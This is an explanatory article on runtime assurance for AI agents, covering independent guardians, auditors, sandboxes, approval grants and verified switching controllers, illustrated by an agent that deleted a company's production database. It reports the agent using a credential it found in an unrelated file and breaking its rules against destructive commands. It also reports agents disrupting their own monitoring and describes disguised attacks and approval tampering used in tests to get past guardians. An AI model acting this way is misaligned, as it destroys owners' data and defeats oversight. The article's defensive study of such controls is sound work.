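# Runtime assurance for AI: independent guardians and auditors that review proposed actions before they run

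## What runtime assurance is and what its parts do

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a system safe when nobody can prove in advance that its control software will always act safely. A separate component sits between that software and the machinery, accounts or data it acts on. This component checks proposed actions just before they run, and can refuse them or substitute safer ones. Control engineers developed the method from the late 1990s on, first for industrial plants and then for aircraft. In 2025 and 2026 it spread, often under other names, to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by calling software tools.

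### One deletion, followed through the parts

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes what happened next, based mostly on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting some storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It made the deletion with an API token, a short code that proves to a service that the caller has permission to act, which it had found in an unrelated file. The storage belonged to the live database. A single call, with no confirmation step on Railway's side, erased the production data and the backups, and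 the whole episode took nine seconds. Railway later said that it had restored the data, but in the meantime some rental firms could not find bookings for customers who had arrived to collect cars.

According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. But this rule was only text in the model's input, so enforcing it depended on the same model that was proposing the deletion. *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, by the developer Patrick Lambert (2026), attributes the failure to having the control and the actor in one place.

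Runtime assurance puts the control outside the agent. In a system that has all the parts, the agent making the same call would be the *policy*, the component that proposes actions. Its *proposed action* would be the delete call, including the target and token, before anything has reached Railway. The call would go first to a *guardian*, a component outside the policy. The guardian can look up what the agent never checked, which is that the task concerns staging, the target holds production data, and no person has requested a deletion. It would then issue a *veto*, a refusal that the policy cannot override. The *fallback* is what the system does in place of the refused action. Here it could leave the storage alone, stop the task and report the credential problem to a developer.

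The *auditor* is separate from both the policy and the guardian, and it checks the guardian's verdicts. People use the word for two jobs. One is a second review before the action runs. If the guardian had wrongly approved the deletion, the call would still have waited for the auditor's agreement, so the auditor could still have saved the database. That delay is worthwhile only for serious actions. The other job is a later check of the record, in which the auditor looks for wrong verdicts among the guardian's approvals and refusals. This check comes too late to save the database, but it can reveal that the guardian has been approving deletions it should have stopped, which helps protect the next one.

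Crane of PocketOS later asked the agent what had happened, and it produced an apology that listed its own violations. The apology was not an audit, because the agent was reporting on its own conduct and because, as Live Science points out, a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation.

### Why the check happens at run time

Aviation's older method is design-time assurance. As described in ASTM standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), engineers assess the risk from each component's failure and show, before the aircraft enters service, that the design meets its safety objectives. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the threshold for commercial aviation as one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot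 show that rate, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

So the evidence has to come largely from analyzing the design, and learned policies are hard to analyze. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), in a marked-up comparison of two editions of F3269, shows the 2017 edition's list of what certifiers normally want and cannot easily get: written requirements, a trace from each requirement to the software, test cases, and proof that the software has no unintended functions. A neural network has no line of code that corresponds to "stay above 500 feet". Researchers have verified some neural controllers mathematically, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

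Formal verification is even harder for large general-purpose models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that it runs into severe problems of scale, and of specification, because someone must first write down what correct behaviour is. They add that a strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system around the model stays within its limits or fails safely in conditions nobody foresaw. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment of its own, but on this point it agrees with what the aviation engineers had concluded about much smaller networks.

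In runtime assurance, engineers prove that a mechanism between the policy and the system keeps the system safe, which is a smaller claim than that the policy itself is safe. Hobbs and colleagues define this mechanism as one that takes the system's current state and the input the policy proposes, and returns the input the system actually receives. It must keep the state within the safety constraints and, subject to that, should change the policy's input as little as possible. The definition doesn't depend on how the policy chose its input, so the proof gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they replace the policy. This is a considerable advantage when developers change models every few months.

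The burden of proof moves from the policy to the guardian and the fallback. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, several of whom helped revise the standard, explain that these parts must reach whatever assurance level the policy's job would have demanded. If the job is safety-critical, the guardian needs the highest level. This is feasible only because neither part has to do the job well, so both can be far simpler than the policy.

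Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements or engineers can verify the policy exhaustively, because a guardian adds cost, parts that can fail and a larger attack surface. ASTM warns designers not to use it as a substitute for designing the policy well. An agent that proposes to delete the production database every week needs to be fixed, even if a guardian blocks the proposal every time.

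### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The original problem was how to introduce new control software while a system is running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described a way to do this and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Lui Sha, one of the paper's four authors, generalized the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). A high-performance subsystem does the work, and a high-assurance subsystem protects it. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as a combination of two algorithms that keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

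Nagarajan and colleagues trace the later history. In 2013, Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to this framework. Two years later, Schierman and colleagues extended it to systems with several fallbacks and to several levels of control, from the inner loop that steadies an aircraft up to mission planning for a fleet. Other researchers adapted it to learned controllers. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes one such design, *Neural Simplex*, which pairs a neural network with a verified baseline controller and a module that switches between them. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues also used a Simplex architecture as the run-time layer in their approach to assuring vehicles and robots that contain foundation models.

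ASTM published F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2017 edition defined a *complex function*, its term for the policy, as software whose behaviour is hard to predict, for reasons that include machine learning. The 2021 edition defines it as any function that has not gone through accepted design assurance. An ordinary commercial autopilot therefore qualifies if it has no documented evidence of that assurance, and a person can also fill the role.

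In a well-known case of runtime assurance, the unverified policy was a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

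In the 2021 architecture, a *safety monitor* watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour, or both, and compares its measurements with a trigger threshold. Designers set this threshold inside the limits that the aircraft must never cross, which leaves time to recover. When the aircraft passes the threshold, the monitor commands a switch to a *recovery function*, and it may switch back when behaviour becomes acceptable again.

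ASTM also defines a runtime assurance system's coverage as the set of conditions in which both some monitor can demonstrably detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can demonstrably keep the aircraft safe. A monitor therefore adds nothing to coverage if it detects a danger for which no recovery exists. The standard requires the designer to ensure that the system is used only within its coverage.

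### The same parts under other names

Writers on software agents have mostly coined their own terms. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a verifier or critic that checks commands against rules and known hazards, an execution gateway that validates commands and tries them in simulation, and a safety supervisor with rules for budgets, escalation and halting. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists shields, pre-execution checks and approval gates for irreversible actions.

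| Part | ASTM F3269 (2021) | Simplex and control engineering | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | complex function | high-performance subsystem; primary or advanced controller | agent; planner |
| Guardian | safety monitor, with its switch | monitor and decision logic; safety filter | verifier or critic; execution gateway; shield; guardrail |
| Fallback | recovery function | high-assurance subsystem; backup controller | safe halt; escalation to a person |

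The match is rough in places. Agent developers often mention rollback alongside these safeguards, but rollback undoes an action that has already run, so it cannot be the fallback for an action the guardian blocked.

The table omits the auditor because F3269 has no such component. Hobbs and colleagues do ask who checks the checker, and their answer is to use a simple mechanism and verify it rigorously before use. A guardian that is itself a language model can't be verified this way, which is why software needs an auditor more than aircraft do. In general, adopting the same arrangement does not give a system the same proofs. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model proposes industrial actions and an independent evaluator decides whether they are admissible, states explicitly that it inherits none of the formal guarantees of a verified system.

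### Two ways for a guardian to be wrong

The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions that the guardian lets through. The *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that it refuses. Suppose an agent proposes 10,020 actions in a month, of which 20 are dangerous, and the guardian refuses 18 of the dangerous actions and 200 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 2 in 20, or 10%, and its false-block rate is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-block rate can produce more mistaken refusals than correct ones. Here, a person reviewing the 218 refusals would find about eleven mistakes for every dangerous action stopped. Either rate is also easy to reduce to zero at the expense of the other. For example, a guardian that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero but blocks every harmless action.

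The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast elevator doors, where a false alarm is a small nuisance and a miss can injure someone, with the collision avoidance system Auto GCAS, whose designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One reason to put preventing collisions last is that pilots can switch the system off, which leaves it unable to prevent any. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do that. A developer tired of refusals may well switch off a coding agent's guardian too.

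### Physical states and digital permissions

For an aircraft or a car, the *safe envelope* is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a wall, where the fallback is braking. At two feet from the wall and 100 miles an hour, the car has not yet violated the safety requirement, but a collision is already certain. Engineers calculate the envelope from the equations of motion and the limits of the brakes. Position, speed and a good model of the car are enough for this, regardless of who is driving or why.

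Whether the PocketOS deletion was routine maintenance depended on whether the owner had asked for it, and the state of the database beforehand could not show that. A guardian for such actions has to establish who authorised what, for which task and on which system. The token showed Railway that its holder could delete the storage, but nobody had given it to the agent for this job. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a way to review changes that agents make to cloud infrastructure, makes a similar distinction. Shields on physical controllers usually enforce formal constraints on states, whereas the paper's gate has to catch mistakes of meaning, and assurance about meaning remains probabilistic.

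Timing differs too. An aircraft approaches the ground over several seconds, so Auto GCAS can wait until after an alert pilot would have reacted. A deletion happens in a single call with no gradual approach, so the guardian has only one chance to stop it, before the call runs. Refusing usually does little harm, though, because a database, unlike an aircraft in flight, can be left untouched for an hour.

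Lambert built a digital guardian of this kind for a personal assistant. Ordinary program code outside the model holds every call that would change data until a person approves it, and the call that then runs must match the approved one byte for byte. The design fails closed by treating any tool not explicitly declared read-only as one that changes data. Lambert writes that this sort of control would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but that is true only if the deletion had to pass through it. By Crane's account, the agent took a token from a file and used it on Railway directly, so a guardian that reviews only the tools it was built for would never have received the call.

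## Choosing which actions are reviewed and keeping the guardian out of the agent's reach

A flight computer's commands normally reach the control surfaces by one path, so a guardian placed on that path can review every command. A software agent has many paths. If it can run shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, it can use any service for which it has a network connection and a working credential, as the PocketOS agent did. The guardian's builder therefore has to list the actions the agent can take and sort them by how reversible they are and how far their effects reach. The builder then has to send the consequential actions to the guardian and close every other route by which they could run.

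### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

The goal of this procedure is *complete mediation*, meaning every consequential action must go through the guardian before it can run. The idea comes from computer security, where it is one of three requirements for a *reference monitor*, the mechanism that decides which programs may use which files and devices. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces these requirements from the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency. The system must always invoke the monitor, the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. None of NIST's baselines include the AC-25 control, not even the one for high-impact systems, which means many sensitive systems never have to meet it.

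NIST's *general reference monitor concept* extends the reference monitor to any mechanism that enforces a constraint, which includes a guardian. A guardian made of a few fixed rules can meet all three requirements: the system always invokes it, the agent cannot alter it, and people can analyse it completely. A guardian that is itself a language model fails the third, because nobody can analyse a large model completely. Its builders can still meet the first two, which depend on how the parts are connected and not on how the guardian reaches its verdicts.

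### Listing and sorting the actions

An inventory of the agent's possible actions should start from what the agent can reach: the files it can read and change, the network addresses it can contact, the accounts it can use, and any credentials in those files, including ones nobody meant it to have. The agent's list of tools is a worse starting point because a coding agent may have a single tool for shell commands, which covers everything from listing a folder to erasing a database.

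*Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the action, and how difficult that would be. *Reach* is how much the action affects beyond the task. An action can be safe by one measure and harmful by the other. Restarting a shared server is easy to reverse but interrupts other people's work, while publishing a confidential file cannot be undone, even though it deletes nothing. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, combined the two measures in a severity scale for grading past sessions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10.

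Some actions do no damage themselves but make later damage easier, and sorting actions by immediate harm would miss them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* groups the product's more than twenty default block rules under four headings. Two cover the expected cases, which are destroying data or sending it outside, and skipping review or interfering with other people's resources. The third covers weakening security, for example by disabling logs or editing the agent's own permissions. The fourth covers acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source, and also includes searching credential stores for usable tokens. Such a rule might have covered the PocketOS agent's use of a token it had come across.

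A command's name is often not enough to determine whether it needs review. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one can leak the company's work. Claude Code's guardian therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it also receives the current state of the repository. The sorting step therefore has to read a call's arguments and sometimes look up facts that the call does not contain.

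The simplest workable rule is to review every action that writes data. OpenAI's workspace agents, which act through a company's connected apps, need human approval for write actions by default, and an agent's builder can also limit the parameters an action accepts. Reviewing every write suits an agent that sends a few emails or updates a few records. But a coding agent may change hundreds of files in an afternoon, and a person who has to approve each edit will soon stop reading them. The two best-documented coding agents therefore use finer-grained rules.

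### Claude Code's tiers and Codex's sandbox

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Most actions never get that far, because Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without review, as do commands that match a narrow rule the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because version control keeps the earlier versions and a developer can inspect the changes later.
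3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, file operations elsewhere on the machine, and the launching of further agents.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, selects actions for review based on where they would run. Its commands normally run in a *sandbox*, which limits the files a program can change and whether it can use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a default sandbox in which Codex may read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands, with the network off. When Codex needs to do more, it asks to run the action outside the sandbox, and a separate model called Auto-review approves or refuses the request.

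| Action | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | runs | runs |
| Edit a file in the project | runs | runs |
| Run a local shell command in the project | classifier reviews it, unless a narrow rule allows it | runs inside the sandbox, without review |
| Change a file elsewhere on the machine | classifier reviews it | Auto-review reviews it |
| Contact an unfamiliar website | classifier reviews it | Auto-review reviews it |

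The difference in the third row greatly affects the guardian's workload. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran unreviewed. The guardian, Auto-review, examined the other 720 (7.2%), approving 713 and refusing 7 (about 1% of those it examined). After four of the refusals, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. These proportions depend on the kind of work and how the sandbox is set up. The snapshot can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because it doesn't show how many of the 9,993 actions that ran were harmful.

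Mistakes have different consequences in the two schemes. If the agent tries to run a destructive local command, Codex's guardian never receives it, but the sandbox confines the damage to the designated folder. Claude Code's guardian does receive the command and may block it. If it doesn't, the command runs with whatever access the user has, unless the user has also turned on Claude Code's built-in sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

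A user of Codex's scheme has to assume the agent may destroy anything inside the sandbox without review. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a model hiding its intentions could take actions inside the sandbox that would never be sent to Auto-review. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk. Neither scheme reviews ordinary file reads, so neither stops the agent from finding a stray credential, and both depend on catching it when the agent uses it.

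### Allow-rules that reopen the gap

Both products let users write *allow-rules*, which exempt matching commands from approval. People write them to avoid interruptions, and many of the rules are far broader than they look. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because Python runs whatever code it receives, and that code can delete files or send data over the network.

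Such rules are common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a shell allow-rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had one for an interpreter such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Even in the second case, nearly a quarter of active users had a rule that let the agent run arbitrary code without review. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users also allowed every command starting with "python".

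*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of a narrow rule from the company's own setup. The command kubectl, which manages clusters of servers, can delete things as well as inspect them. The rule lets Codex run it without review only with the subcommands that display information.

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code ignores broad rules known to permit arbitrary code, including blanket shell access, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for package managers' run commands. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force. The settings file does not change, and the broad rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic concedes that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete, so some rules that permit arbitrary code may stay in force.

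Setting rules aside also doesn't protect people who turn the checks off. In the same 2026 figures, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, which may have lowered that share, but users who had already set a different default keep it. An organisation can also take the choice away from users. OpenAI's administrators set requirements for Codex that employees cannot override, including one that permits only sandboxed modes.

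### Closing the other routes

After deciding which actions need review, the builder has to make sure they cannot run without it. How well this works depends on where the guardian intercepts them.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that intercepts an agent's tool calls. It attaches to the client library, the code through which a program communicates with a language model, and takes one added line to install. When the model's response contains a tool call, AEGIS pauses the call and sends its name and arguments to a separate gateway. The gateway extracts all the text in the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and checks it against the organisation's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and the agent stays suspended while the call is on hold. AEGIS works with 14 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use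 to build agents.

The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-block rate of 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries that used "or" in a way that resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible beside the seconds a language model takes to respond. The attack result is weaker than it looks because the researchers built the suite from documented techniques, and the gateway's patterns also target documented techniques. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, a perfect score on so few would be compatible with a true miss rate of around 6%.

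AEGIS does not cover calls made outside the client library it has modified, a limit that Yuan and colleagues state and that matters more for complete mediation. If an agent starts a program that contacts a server, the gateway receives the command that started the program but not the program's request to the server.

Intercepting actions further from the agent covers more routes but gives the guardian less information to judge them by. A sandbox constrains every program the agent starts, whatever the tool call contained, but it detects only attempts to change a file or open a connection, not the reasons for them. A filter on outgoing network traffic covers every program on the machine. OpenAI runs Codex behind such a filter, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In the PocketOS case, a filter like this might have stopped the call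 to Railway, but a company that hosts its database with Railway could well have listed it as an expected destination. The service that holds the data can cover every route, including requests made with tokens nobody remembers issuing. Railway could have required confirmation from any caller, though it had little way to know that this agent's task concerned only staging.

Careful builders use several positions because each one misses something. The tool-call guardian judges the purpose of a proposed call, and the sandbox and network filter catch actions that don't go through a tool call.

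An agent can also get around review by delegating part of its task to a second agent, which takes its instructions from the first agent instead of the user. A guardian watching only the second agent would then find every step properly requested. Claude Code's classifier checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while there is still evidence of what the user asked for, and can block it. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, in case something that agent read has misled it, but this check only attaches a warning.

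### Where the guardian runs

If the agent can edit the guardian's rules or delete its log, the guardian's protection lasts only until the agent does so. An agent can do this without malice, since it may treat a safety check as an obstacle to finishing its task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents on two internal coding tasks had disrupted the monitoring of their behaviour.

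To prevent this, the guardian runs as a separate process, so the agent cannot stop or change it. It has separate credentials, so permission to carry out a dangerous action belongs to a component the agent does not control. The policy file and the log are stored where the agent cannot write.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and measured a system along these lines. The title refers to an old rule in accounting, that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. Jing divides the work among four roles:

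- The *planner* drafts actions. It is the only role the agent plays.
- The *policy gate* is the guardian. It applies 17 fixed rules and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny, or ask a person. If nobody answers in time, the request counts as denied.
- The *privileged executor* carries out approved actions, after checking the approval again.
- The *auditor* reviews the log on a schedule and reports unresolved items, but takes no part in the decision to run an action.

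The gate, its rules, the log and the auditor are all outside the area where the agent can write. The whole system is 1,635 lines of code, small enough for someone to read in full, which is the third requirement for a reference monitor. Jing also stored digests of the gate and its policy file out of the agent's reach. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing the file changes its digest, so later tampering would be detectable.

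A log can lose records even if the agent cannot write to it. With no agent attacking it, Jing's log lost about 10% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31% when eight did. A lock that let only one process write at a time eliminated the loss but made each write about four and a half times slower.

OpenAI applies the same principles to Codex in other ways. It stores Codex's login credentials in the operating system's secure keyring, which at least keeps them out of ordinary files. EconoTimes reports that Codex's monitoring runs in the service that handles requests to the model, outside the agent's direct control. An agent has to call its model to decide on each step, so it cannot easily avoid a monitor there. However, a program it has already started can keep running without the model. OpenAI is also working towards a rule that would fail closed for whole categories of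 internal workload. The rule would automatically stop any category without a valid safety case, which is a documented argument that its monitoring is adequate.

Separation is harder to maintain when agents run all the time. A *persistent agent* stays active, responds to messages and alerts as they arrive, and keeps its access between tasks. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, quotes an OpenAI engineer whose team has one that can trace a fault, write a fix and merge it into the shared code. OpenClaw Enterprise is a control plane, a layer of services that manages such agents and their permissions from outside. It began at OpenAI, which later donated it to an independent foundation. It puts hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted workloads and adds sandboxing, reviews by language models and fine-grained permissions. In *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, OpenAI lists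 similar parts for its own use: trusted control-plane services, the Codex sandbox, Auto-review, agent identity and observability. There are no measurements yet of how well the combination works. When Lin announced the platform in September 2026, it had not reached version 1.0, and organisations were using it for internal pilots.

### What separation gains and what it costs

Jing tested the four-role design on 313 cases: 54 harmless tasks, 74 plainly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations disguised to get past the rules, 31 attempts to alter an action after approval or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. The main comparison uses the 117 disguised operations that could have run.

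| Set-up | Disguised dangerous actions let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches text in commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Four-role design plus sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the last large drop in misses, from 36 to 9, but also for all six false blocks of harmless tasks. Jing traces these blocks to mismatched boundaries, since the gate permitted work in some places where the sandbox did not allow writing, and an approved action could therefore still fail. Matching the boundaries more closely should recover some of those tasks without making the gate more lenient, though Jing did not test this.

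The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour, not from running every case. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it had an effect, or 7.6%. The two rates agree partly by luck, because the model had predicted none of the five successes. Three of the five deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox permits changes, a risk that Codex's users also accept. Another escaped the sandbox and deleted a file outside the workspace. Comparing results with the sandbox on and off gives firmer evidence of its value. Out of 88 attacks, the sandbox stopped 45 that ran without it, and removing it never helped.

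The table leaves out the plainly dangerous operations, 23% of which the final set-up still let through. Jing counts a request for human approval as permission, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent might answer its own request, so some of that 23% may be actions that a person would have refused. In the tests with deliberate faults, the system failed closed in 87.5% of cases but not in the other four.

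For comparison, Jing gave three language models a written instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action, and presented 150 of the cases to each model five times. The models permitted 78% of the dangerous operations, again counting a request for approval as permission. The best of the three, Claude Opus 5, let through 90% of the disguised operations and failed to carry out 3% of the harmless ones. The four-role design was tested on a different sample, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference in misses is too large for sampling to explain. These models were acting on an instruction in their own input, like the one the PocketOS agent ignored, so the result is weak evidence about a separate model that reviews another's actions, as Auto-review and Claude Code's classifier do.

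### Binding an approval to one action

An action can change between approval and execution. An agent might submit a script for review, get approval, and then edit the script before it runs. The edit may be a bug fix or the work of an attacker, but either way the script that runs is not the one the guardian approved.

In Jing's first version, the gate recorded a digest of the agent's stated intention but did not check the file that would run. In a live test, two of seven altered scripts deleted a decoy file. Jing then had the gate record a digest of the file itself, which the executor recomputes immediately before running the file. After that change, none of the seven scripts ran. Across the 31 benchmark cases of altered actions and misused approvals, this check alone raised the share blocked from 61% to 90%.

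An approval should also work only once. Permission to delete a particular temporary folder today should not let the agent delete a new folder of the same name next week. An earlier version of Jing's system blocked only 78% of attempts to reuse an approval. The fixed version blocked all of them, because the executor now marks each approval as used when it acts on it. Jing's benchmark exposed both flaws and two others, all of which design reviews had missed.

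Even if the action that runs exactly matches the one the guardian approved, it may no longer be safe, because conditions can change after approval. For example, a guardian might approve deleting a storage volume because it holds only test data, but someone might then move customer records onto it before the deletion runs.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a set of requirements called EBL-Core. The guardian decides only on a final action with every parameter filled in, not on a plan or a request in ordinary language. Its decision records the action and the policy, evidence and time on which the decision is based. Every required piece of evidence must be valid, and evidence that is missing, out of date, contradictory or of unknown status does not count towards approval. If all the conditions hold, a separate step can issue an *execution grant*,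 a permission for that one action. When the agent tries to use the grant, the system checks the conditions again, and it refuses the action or requires a new decision if anything relevant has changed. In the example, this check would find that the evidence about the volume no longer held. A grant ends permanently when it is used, expires or is revoked.

EBL-Core also separates a root policy from an operational policy, which can add requirements but cannot remove or weaken any in the root policy. Following this design would avoid the problem with broad allow-rules, because a user's rule could make the guardian stricter but could not exempt a command from review.

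Wu and colleagues implemented the requirements for one kind of action, financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. A grant that worked twice would pay a supplier twice. The program is a demonstration that stores its grants in memory, so it shows that the rules are workable, but not that a production system following them would be secure.

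Wu and colleagues also say that EBL-Core does not itself provide complete mediation, which depends on each deployment. A grant protects something only if the action cannot run without one. Railway accepted the token alone, so a grant system at PocketOS would have saved the database only if the token had been kept where the agent could not read it, by an executor that required a grant before using it.

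## Guardians that enforce explicit rules or physical limits

The oldest way for a guardian to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones is to calculate. For a car or an aircraft, it uses the laws of motion to calculate whether an action would leave enough room to recover. For a payment or a deletion, it checks the details of the action against a written rule. Such a guardian is simple enough to analyse completely, but it can misjudge an action if its information about the world is wrong or incomplete.

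### Switching to the fallback in time

A *switching guardian* either passes the policy's action unchanged or gives control to the fallback. At each check it takes three steps:

1. It predicts the state the system would reach if the proposed action ran until the next check.
2. It tests whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state.
3. If the fallback could, the guardian passes the action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback immediately, while the fallback can still work.

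The second step checks whether the state is inside the safe envelope, because a state can satisfy every safety rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards an obstacle, and the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the guardian's decision, the car covers another 6 m first. The guardian must therefore act while the obstacle is still at least 46 m away.

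This assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but the policy is still in control then and may be accelerating. At 2 m/s², the car covers 6.09 m during the delay and reaches 20.6 m/s, and braking from that speed takes another 42.4 m, for a total of about 48.5 m. Nearly all of the extra 2.5 m comes from the higher speed at which braking begins, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A designer who doesn't trust the policy has to assume the worst it could do during the delay and use the larger figure.

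The time between checks matters in the same way. A guardian that checks ten times a second might find the car just outside the threshold, pass the action, and check again only when the car is 2 m closer. The threshold has to be further out to allow for this.

The safe envelope also depends on the fallback. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², stopping takes 100 m, so a state that was safe on dry tarmac may be outside the envelope. A fallback that can swerve as well as brake has a larger envelope. The *viability kernel* is the largest envelope that any controller could achieve. An envelope's boundary is often hard to calculate in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a guardian that instead simulates the fallback from the predicted state and checks whether the system ends up somewhere safe. Computers have only recently become fast enough to do this for complicated systems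 while they are running.

### NASA's proofs

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved that the switching design keeps a system safe even when the policy is a black box. The researchers, at NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote the proof in PVS, a program that checks every logical step. To apply their theorem to a particular system, an engineer has to establish three facts:

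- The system starts in a safe state, and either the guardian's condition for leaving the policy in charge holds or the fallback can take over successfully.
- While the policy runs under regular checks, the system stays safe, and whenever the guardian's condition fails, the fallback can still take over successfully.
- Once the fallback takes over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

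None of these involves how the policy chooses its actions, but the second requires a limit on what the policy can physically do between checks. In the paper's example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop short of a wall. Any policy is allowed as long as the vehicle's acceleration stays below a known maximum.

While working through this proof, the researchers found that the system must have a maximum time between checks. For a vehicle that starts 100 m from the point it must not pass and can speed up or brake at 5 m/s², their formula gives a maximum of about 4.5 seconds. In that time, the vehicle could cover 50 m at full acceleration, and it would then need the remaining 50 m to stop.

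*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024) extends the same team's work to drones. It covers following another drone, avoiding an oncoming one, and staying inside a set airspace. To avoid an oncoming drone, the fallback moves the drone sideways. Suppose each drone flies at up to 15 m/s, they must stay 50 m apart, and the fallback can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². Moving 50 m sideways takes 5 seconds, and the gap closes by 150 m in that time. If the guardian checks once a second, the gap can close by another 30 m between checks. By the paper's formula, the guardian must switch to the fallback when the drones are 230 m apart. If it checks ten times a second, it can switch at 203 m, so more frequent checks let the policy fly for longer without interference.

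In the drone paper, the policy can also regain control. In the oncoming case, it can resume once the other drone is more than the required distance behind. The researchers proved that the system stays safe through these changes of control and that the fallback can return the drone to a state in which the policy may resume.

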